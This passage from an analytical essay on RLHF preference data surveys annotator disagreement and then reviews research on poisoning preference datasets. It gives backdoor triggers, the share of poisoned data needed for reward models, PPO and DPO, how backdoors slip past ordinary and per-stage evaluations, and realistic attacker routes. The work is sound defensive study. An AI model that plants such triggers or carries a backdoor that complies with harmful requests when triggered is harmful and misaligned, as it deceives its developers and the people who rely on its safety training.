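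Averaging the ratings offers a fairer comparison with a majority vote, since both leave one label per response. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229 compared with the untrained models, almost as much as keeping all ratings (0.242) and much more than a majority vote (0.158). Dataset size therefore can't fully explain why a majority vote reduced toxicity less. An average can reflect one person's very high toxicity rating even when two others disagree, whereas a majority vote ignores it.

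The differences between groups are statistically significant, but it is less clear that group membership caused them. Ali and colleagues do not report repeating the training with different seeds. The differences were consistent across seven base models, which partly compensates for this. But each comparison used the same two sets of ratings for all seven models, so any peculiarity of the people who gave those ratings would affect every model.

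The sets were also fairly small. The study's 138 Black participants supplied 690 toxicity ratings and 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Because each person rated five randomly chosen responses, these ratings covered at most 690 of the 1,761 responses, and the White participants may have rated different ones. People within each group also disagreed considerably. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity.

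A useful check would be to train models on two random samples from the same group. If those models also differed by 3 to 5 points, the results would show that exchanging individuals matters, whatever group they belong to. The narrow range of prompts is another limitation, since these groups might disagree more than usual about gender. However, the effects are much smaller than those in the experiments with controlled opinion mixtures, which used only questions where the groups' most common answers differed.

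### Language models as annotators

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of reward models for which language models replaced most human annotation. Human annotators first checked a relatively small set of pairs, using search engines and language models. A group of language models then labelled similar pairs, with examples of the human labels in their prompts. This stage produced about a million pairs. For tens of millions more, reward models and language models were used to select which labels to keep and which to revise, without further human work. The final training set had 26 million pairs, so a consistent preference among a few annotators could spread to a very large number of labels.

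Language models that replace human annotators may not reproduce their preferences. Jha asked three open models to judge pairs from MultiPref and compared their choices with the human labels. On pairs where a model's choice did not depend on the order of the responses, all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. When he included all pairs, the gaps shrank to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points. The models may have been trained on crowdworkers' labels, which could explain the gaps, but Jha could not test this without knowing what data their developers had used.

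The way a developer asks for a judgement can matter even more. When Jha swapped the order of the two responses, the models reversed their choices on 24% to 45% of pairs. When he changed only the output format, one model repeated its earlier choice on just 47% of pairs. Liu and colleagues randomised the order, which prevents a preference for one position from consistently favouring a particular kind of response but does not correct a tendency to side with crowdworkers.

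Replacing one language model annotator with another also changes labels. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), each pair of models gave conflicting safety labels on 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, even when both models came from the same family. The researchers estimate that relabelling the data with different human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. They extrapolated this range from the models' disagreement, based on earlier findings that people disagree about safety more than models do.

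A developer can also collect labels from its own users. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) point out that users are well placed to judge answers to their own questions but have no incentive to choose carefully. They propose showing each user responses from a stronger and a weaker model, then estimating the user's attentiveness from how often they prefer the stronger model's response. A careful user with unusual tastes could look inattentive, so filtering labels by this measure might remove real disagreement along with careless choices.

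### The same annotators in a different state

Labels could change even if the annotators stay the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material might alter what people prefer, which they describe as a shift in the rater's state. For example, someone who has spent hours reviewing violent content might come to favour warmer, more reassuring responses.

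If $p_s$ is the probability that annotators in state $s$ prefer one response to another, the data reflect the average of $p_s$ over the states in which people worked. Temporary moods that push different people in different directions behave like random errors. But if working conditions push most annotators the same way, collecting more labels in the same conditions does not remove the bias. Suppose annotators prefer blunt feedback 60% of the time when rested and 45% when exhausted. If half the labels come from exhausted annotators, the recorded share is 52.5%. If the reference model gives blunt answers half the time and β = 0.1, an ideally trained policy would then give them 73% of the time, compared with 98% if every annotator had been rested.

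Checks of agreement between annotators could miss such a shift, because the judgements of people working under the same conditions may change in the same way. To detect it, a developer would have to record when and under what conditions annotators worked, and ask them to judge some of the same pairs at different times.

So far this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests and a pilot study but report no measured effect on preference labels or trained models. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators and people who label unsafe material, not from people who compare chatbot responses.

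### Ways of preserving disagreement

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to train on every annotator's label instead of a majority vote. In principle, a Bradley–Terry model would then predict a probability near one half for evenly divided pairs. But Zhang and colleagues found that even their reward models trained on all the labels gave divided pairs almost as large a gap in score as pairs on which annotators agreed. Models trained on aggregated scores in HelpSteer2 had the same problem. Their predicted scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, 1.22 when they were divided, and 0.86 when most considered the responses tied.

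Training on such rewards pushes a policy almost as strongly towards one side of a divided question as towards an answer that nearly everyone prefers. For this reason, both Zhang and colleagues and Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution indicates that people may disagree about the response. Zhang and colleagues' version scored 0.16 higher than ordinary reward models at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

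Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response, using a dataset that combines helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Some prompts get around a model's safety training by setting these two goals against each other, so a response that complies would score highly on helpfulness and poorly on harmlessness. Penalising responses with a wide distribution of scores greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred the unsafe answer. However, this rule favours responses that nobody strongly dislikes, so it could make a policy evasive on subjects where people legitimately disagree.

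*Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies the same idea to language models that act as judges, training them to predict the full distribution of human judgements for a comparison instead of a single winner. The predictions still depend on who supplied the judgements, so they describe disagreement within that group and may miss preferences absent from it.

A developer could instead train a separate model for each group, as Ali and colleagues did for their experiments. This would prevent a large group from outvoting a small one. But each model would have less data, so a few unusual annotators would have more influence on it. Ali and colleagues also found low agreement within their groups, which suggests that a model for "liberals" or "women" would still average over many conflicting preferences.

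Xu and colleagues suggest a different approach for cases that require a single answer. Courts reach a binding decision by majority vote but publish dissenting opinions, and an AI system could likewise give one answer and explain the main objections to it. Users would still see the disagreement, but someone would have to decide which view becomes the main answer and which objections to mention.

### What developers disclose

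All of these methods need individual labels, which many datasets do not include. Jha considered four datasets for his comparison but could use only two. PRISM has one participant per conversation, so no two people rated the same response. The version of HelpSteer2 that he considered gives combined scores and does not identify the annotators. Its original release also left out responses on which annotators strongly disagreed, although Nvidia later helped make the individual ratings public.

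Companies that train leading models reveal even less. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis that found that after 2022, developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether a company changed its annotators between two versions of a model, let alone how much of the difference in behaviour comes from that change.

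## Deliberately poisoned preference data

Someone who tampers with preference data can choose which comparisons to change and in which direction. Poisoning experiments therefore come closer to measuring worst-case sensitivity than experiments with random errors or new annotators. In Bayesian terms, the attacker is looking for one end of a global range, such as the largest change in behaviour that altering 1% of the data could cause. No attacker can try every possible alteration, so a successful attack shows only that the worst case is at least that bad.

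### Why chosen changes go further

If 60 of 100 comparisons favour a blunt answer over a flattering one, deliberately flipping labels in one direction changes the blunt answer's count five times as much, on average, as flipping the same number at random, because random flips partly cancel out. The difference grows as the split gets closer to even, because random flips cancel out more while each deliberate flip still changes the count by one.

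A trigger gives the attacker a second advantage. Suppose the reward gap between the two answers has a common part and an extra part that applies only when the prompt contains the trigger. No clean comparison contains the trigger, so the clean data give no information about the extra part. If that part has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ten poisoned comparisons that all favour flattery move the most probable gap on triggered prompts from 0.41 to −1.47. On other prompts, the gap stays close to 0.41. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 0.1, an ideally trained policy would answer bluntly 98% of the time without the trigger and almost never with it.

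The result is nearly the same with a thousand clean comparisons as with a million. Without a trigger, the same ten entries would only lower the blunt share of a thousand comparisons from 60% to 59.4%. Ten entries is too few in practice, because a real model has to learn to recognise the trigger from text. But the example shows why researchers worry most about backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only with a trigger.

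Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, measured how much a trigger helps an attacker. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on a public dataset of 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness. Without a trigger, an attacker had to flip the labels on a carefully selected 25% of the data to do as much damage as flipping a random 50%, the point at which labels carry no information. With a trigger, poisoning 0.5% to 5% of the data had a clear effect.

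### Doses for reward models and policies

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an annotator who wants the finished model to comply with any harmful request that contains a trigger. They used the same harmlessness data and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller version scored the safer response higher in 73% of test pairs. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, about 212 entries, this fell to 43% when the trigger was present. With 5% poisoned, it fell to 28%, about what reversing every choice of the clean model would give. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed between 74% and 75% throughout, so an ordinary test of the reward model would not have revealed the problem.

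After PPO, the backdoor appeared in the policy only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, ten times the share that had already disrupted the reward model. PPO can reinforce only answers that the policy produces. Poisoning more of the data puts more triggered prompts into PPO training, which gives the policy more chances to produce a harmful answer for PPO to reinforce.

Even 5% may be too low for an attack on the reward model alone. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that poisoning 5% of the preference data used for the reward model and PPO did not lead to a meaningful number of harmful answers. They got a strong backdoor only when they also poisoned the earlier supervised training. Rando and Tramèr also included their poisoned examples in that earlier stage, for simplicity. This may explain part of the difference in results,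 although they state that the attack also works without it. The two studies also used different models and measures of success.

DPO can learn from a harmful answer in the data without waiting for the model to generate one, so it should need less poisoned data. Pathmanathan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. When they poisoned a random 4% of the data, Llama 2 7B averaged 3.43 on triggered prompts after five passes through the data. Poisoning only 0.5% gave an average of 3.42 when they selected the entries using a model trained on the clean data, and 2.26 when they selected them at random.

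This eightfold saving depends on the measure and the length of training. After two passes, the selected 0.5% scored 2.09 and the random 4% scored 2.45. When a reward model trained on clean data judged the answers instead, the selected 0.5% fell short of the random 4% even after five passes. Rando and Tramèr also found no consistent advantage from selection against reward models.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested other behaviours with DPO. The table compares how much preference data each study poisoned and what it measured.

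| Study | Training | Share poisoned | Result on prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model | 0.5% | Safer response scores higher in 43% of pairs, down from 73% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model and PPO | 5% | Answers score clearly lower on a clean reward model |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Reward model and PPO | 5% | No meaningful compliance with harmful requests |
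| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | 2% | Compliance with all harmful requests |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, random entries | 4% | Harm rating of 3.4 out of 5 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO, selected entries | 0.5% | Harm rating of 3.4 out of 5 |
| Fu and colleagues | DPO | 3% | A chosen name or topic appears in 1 to 82 percentage points more answers, depending on the model |
| Wu and colleagues | DPO | 10% | Unprompted negative opinions in 7% or 30% of answers, depending on the model |

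These outcomes differ too much for the doses to be compared on a single scale. A reward model that ranks most test pairs wrongly has failed, but this may have little effect on what users see. A harm rating of 3.4 is an average over many answers, and compliance with every request is a much stricter standard. The table still supports a rough conclusion that a few percent of the data is often enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, and that an attack through a separate reward model needs more. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports high success at a similar dose, 2%, for DPO on models that handle images as well as text.

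### Twenty-two models, eight scenarios

PoisonBench is the broadest of these studies. Fu and colleagues trained 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used eight attack scenarios. In four, the attacker wanted the model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a trigger was present, and poisoned 3% of about 161,000 comparisons. In the other four, the attacker wanted triggered answers to be less helpful, truthful, honest or faithful to instructions, and poisoned 5% of about 62,000 comparisons.

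The increase depended on both the model and the target. Averaged over the four mention scenarios, it was 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B and 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. The same dose raised the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that mentioned Trump by 86 points, but the share that mentioned Tesla by only 6.

Attacks on helpfulness worked on every model. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 64 to 16 on a 100-point scale, and the smallest drop for any model was 21 points. Honesty never fell by more than 12 points. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost exactly like models trained on clean data.

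Larger models were not reliably more resistant to poisoning. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase in mentions was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was slightly more resistant. Rando and Tramèr found no clear difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Fu and colleagues also varied the dose from 0.01% to 5% for three models and found a log-linear relationship. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, the frequency $f$ of mentions at a poisoned share $r$ is approximately

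$$\log f = 154\,r - 7.36$$

Each additional percentage point of poisoned data therefore multiplies the frequency by 4.7. Fu and colleagues conclude that even minimal poisoning can change behaviour substantially, but because the frequency grows exponentially, the first poisoned entries raise it the least. By the formula, poisoning 0.1% of the data raises the frequency only from 0.064% to 0.074%.

The formula also predicts poorly at higher doses. It gives a frequency of 6.5% at a dose of 3%, where the main experiment found 65%, and an impossible 140% at a dose of 5%. Extrapolating in a straight line from the slope at a dose of zero is even less accurate, predicting a rise of 0.3 percentage points at 3%. Anyone who tested only tiny doses and extrapolated this way would have concluded that this model was safe.

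The wording of the trigger can matter as much as the model. The share of Llama-3-8B's answers that mentioned Tesla rose by 6 percentage points when the trigger was an ordinary question, and by 85 to 97 points when it was a phrase that did not fit the conversation. Rando and Tramèr had found that all the triggers they tried worked about equally well on reward models, so the difference may arise in DPO or depend on the behaviour the attacker wants.

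Backdoors can extend beyond the exact triggers in the training data, though unevenly. When Fu and colleagues used the years 2024 and 2025 as triggers and attached 2022 and 2023 to the clean data, Llama-3-8B also became unhelpful for 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data. Rewording a trigger sentence shrank the drop in the same model's helpfulness from 48 points to between 2 and 19. A tester who guesses the general idea of a trigger but not its wording could easily dismiss the smaller drop as noise.

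### Learning the comparisons without the behaviour

In a paper published in October 2026, Wu and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on preference data in which 10% of the pairs favoured a response with a negative opinion of AI. The topic itself was the trigger. After training, they measured which response in each poisoned pair the model assigned the higher probability, and how often it produced an unrequested negative opinion on new prompts about AI.

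| Model | Poisoned pairs ranked as the attacker wanted, before → after | Behaviour on new prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

Both models had learned almost every poisoned comparison, but mostly did not show the behaviour. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because DPO trains a relative preference. If a particular long response has a probability of one in $10^{40}$, training could make it a thousand times as probable as its rival and the model would still never write it. A topic is also a vaguer trigger than a fixed phrase, which may have made it harder for the models to transfer what they learned.

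Supervised training directly raises the probability of the attacker's response. In the main experiments by Wu and colleagues, which used supervised training on other tasks, backdoors worked on 82% to 100% of new prompts containing the trigger, at doses of 2% to 10%. Fu and colleagues made a closer comparison using Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Poisoning the preference data increased mentions by an average of 4 points, while poisoning the supervised data increased them by 86.

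This gap is a reason to be cautious about any measure of sensitivity that uses only the loss on stored comparisons, as most influence estimates do, because by that measure Qwen2.5-7B had learned the attack completely.

### How many entries an attack needs

Theoretical and experimental results seem to conflict on whether poisoning gets harder as datasets grow. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derived bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must supply to impose a whole target policy. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the number the attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

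In the two-answer example, suppose 60% of labels favour the blunt answer and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. An attacker wants a policy trained with DPO at β = 0.1 to flatter 90% of the time on all prompts. DPO reaches that policy when 44.5% of labels favour the blunt answer, so in a dataset of a million comparisons the attacker has to flip about 155,000 labels or add about 347,000 flattering ones. At β = 1, the attacker would have to flip half of all the labels.

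Yang and colleagues derive a general lower bound on flips for policies whose log-probabilities are, apart from a normalising term, linear in a fixed set of features. When every feature vector has length at most 1, flipping a label shifts the gradient of the DPO loss by a fixed vector of length at most $2\beta$, whatever the current parameters. Together, the shifts have to cancel $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy, so the number of flips is at least

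$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

If the two answers in the example have opposite features of length 1 and there is no additional penalty on the parameters, this gives 15.5 flips per hundred, exactly the number required. In the example, the attack needs fewer flips when the penalty strength β is smaller, even though β is in the denominator, because $g^\dagger$ also contains β. Pathmanathan and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments.

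An attacker limited to flipping labels also has to work with the comparisons that exist, so some targets cannot be reached however many labels are flipped. Where an attack is possible, it may require fewer flips than it first appears. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that many different sets of labels lead to the same fitted reward, so one can look for a smaller attack with the same effect as a given one. The reduction is largest when the reward model has few features relative to the number of comparisons. The analysis assumes that the attacker can change label probabilities by any fraction, which is only an approximation when each comparison has a single label. Still, it implies that published experiments may have used more poisoned data than they needed.

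Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about dataset size in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding the same number of poisoned documents to each training set. With 250 poisoned documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough for any model. In supervised fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack succeeded, while increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

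I think most of the conflict is explained by whether the clean data contradict the poisoned data. An attacker who wants to change behaviour on all prompts needs more poisoned entries as the dataset grows, because every clean label counts against the change. When the attack uses a trigger, as in the example with ten poisoned comparisons, almost no clean labels contradict it, so the number of poisoned entries matters more than their share of the dataset.

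Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number sequences associated with a trigger name, written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to speak German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary sequences without the name to the training data, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that contained the name and on none of the others. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples supply a contrast, because if every example contains the trigger, nothing in the data ties the unusual behaviour to the trigger in particular. Preference datasets with a small share of poisoned examples already contain plenty of this contrast.

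Both of these studies used pretraining or supervised data. Souly and colleagues did not test preference data. They note that earlier poisoning studies, including those by Rando and Tramèr and by Fu and colleagues, did not examine how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. When a researcher poisons more examples in a dataset of fixed size, the number and share of poisoned examples rise together, so their effects can't be separated.

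One older result suggests that a backdoor's strength depends more on the share of poisoned data than on the number of poisoned examples. Rando and Tramèr ran PPO for two passes with 3% of the data poisoned. The policy was trained on more poisoned prompts in total than in one pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. But the second pass repeated the same prompts, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding new ones.

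Large datasets would be much easier to poison if an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned comparisons rather than their share of the data. The 212 selected entries that affected DPO in a set of 42,537 might then also be enough in a set of a million, whereas an attacker would need about 5,000 if the share mattered. A direct test would keep 200 poisoned comparisons fixed and vary the number of clean ones from a few thousand to several hundred thousand.

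### Defences and how well they work

Fu and colleagues tested defences at several stages. The most successful one that needed no knowledge of the attack was a filter that kept only the 10% of preference data with the highest scores for instruction following. It reduced the drop in helpfulness on triggered prompts from 48 to 8 points for Llama-3-8B and from 50 to 6 for Qwen-1.5-14B. However, the experiment does not separate the benefit of removing poisoned entries from any benefit of training on far fewer comparisons.

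Screening the finished model's answers with a separate safety model reduced the drop only from 48 points to 47.5. The safety model detects dangerous content, which useless answers rarely contain.

Losses designed for noisy labels did not help much either. In a test with Llama-2-7B, the average attack success was 30.0 with standard DPO, 28.6 with robust DPO and 22.7 with IPO. Robust DPO assumes that every comparison is equally likely to be mislabelled, which is not true of poisoned data. IPO did better, perhaps because it avoids extreme margins, but its ordinary answers differed more from those of a clean model.

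A backdoor is much easier to remove once someone has found it. Retraining on triggered prompts with normal answers cut Llama-3-8B's mentions of Trump from 7,397 in 8,552 responses to 18, compared with 36 for a clean model. A second method, which trains the model to avoid the poisoned responses, cut them to zero, which removed ordinary mentions too. The first method requires knowing the trigger and the second requires having the poisoned data, and a developer with either has already solved most of the problem.

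Clean training at a later stage also suppresses backdoors, but it may not remove them. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor during supervised training, and clean DPO or PPO reduced compliance with triggered harmful requests almost to zero. Poisoning a small share of the preference data restored the backdoor. When 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) were poisoned during supervised training, poisoning 1% or less of the DPO data was enough for nearly complete success. With DPO poisoning alone, complete success required 2% in the smallest model they tested. Someone who checks each stage separately could conclude that neither amount of poisoning is dangerous.

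Inspecting a suspicious source separately has a similar weakness. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a developer who trained a test model on the 5,000 poisoned sequences alone would have seen no German. A safer check is to train one model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without the source, then compare them. Even then, the developer has to include the trigger in the test prompts.

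Ordinary evaluations can make a poisoned dataset look beneficial. In the DPO experiment by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's helpfulness score rose from 58 to 77 during the poisoned training. Much of that gain probably came from the 90% of the data that was clean, but a developer comparing scores would have had good reason to use the dataset.

### Who could change the data

The experiments give the attacker different kinds of access. Rando and Tramèr's attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and labels the responses, for a company that reuses those prompts for PPO and does not check the labels. If 40 contractors labelled equal shares, roughly as in the InstructGPT project, poisoning 5% of the data would require two of them to cooperate and mislabel everything. Poisoning 0.5% would take a fifth of one person's work. This attack would be harder if one person wrote the prompts and another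 judged the responses.

Pathmanathan and colleagues assume an attacker with more access, who can train the developer's model on the clean data before deciding what to change. The resulting selections did not transfer well between models. The most influential 0.5% of entries for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with those for two other models, which shared 22% with each other. An outsider could get this access when a developer uses a public dataset and an open model, but an annotator at a company with private data probably could not. Fu and colleagues let the attacker rewrite responses in some scenarios, which most annotators cannot do.

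An attacker without inside access can publish a poisoned dataset and wait for developers to adopt it. Wu and colleagues consider this route, which may be the more realistic one now that language models supply many of the labels and developers often combine public datasets. An attacker could also poison the feedback collected from chatbot users, since anyone with an account can provide it. Rando and Tramèr raised this possibility in 2023 but did not test it.
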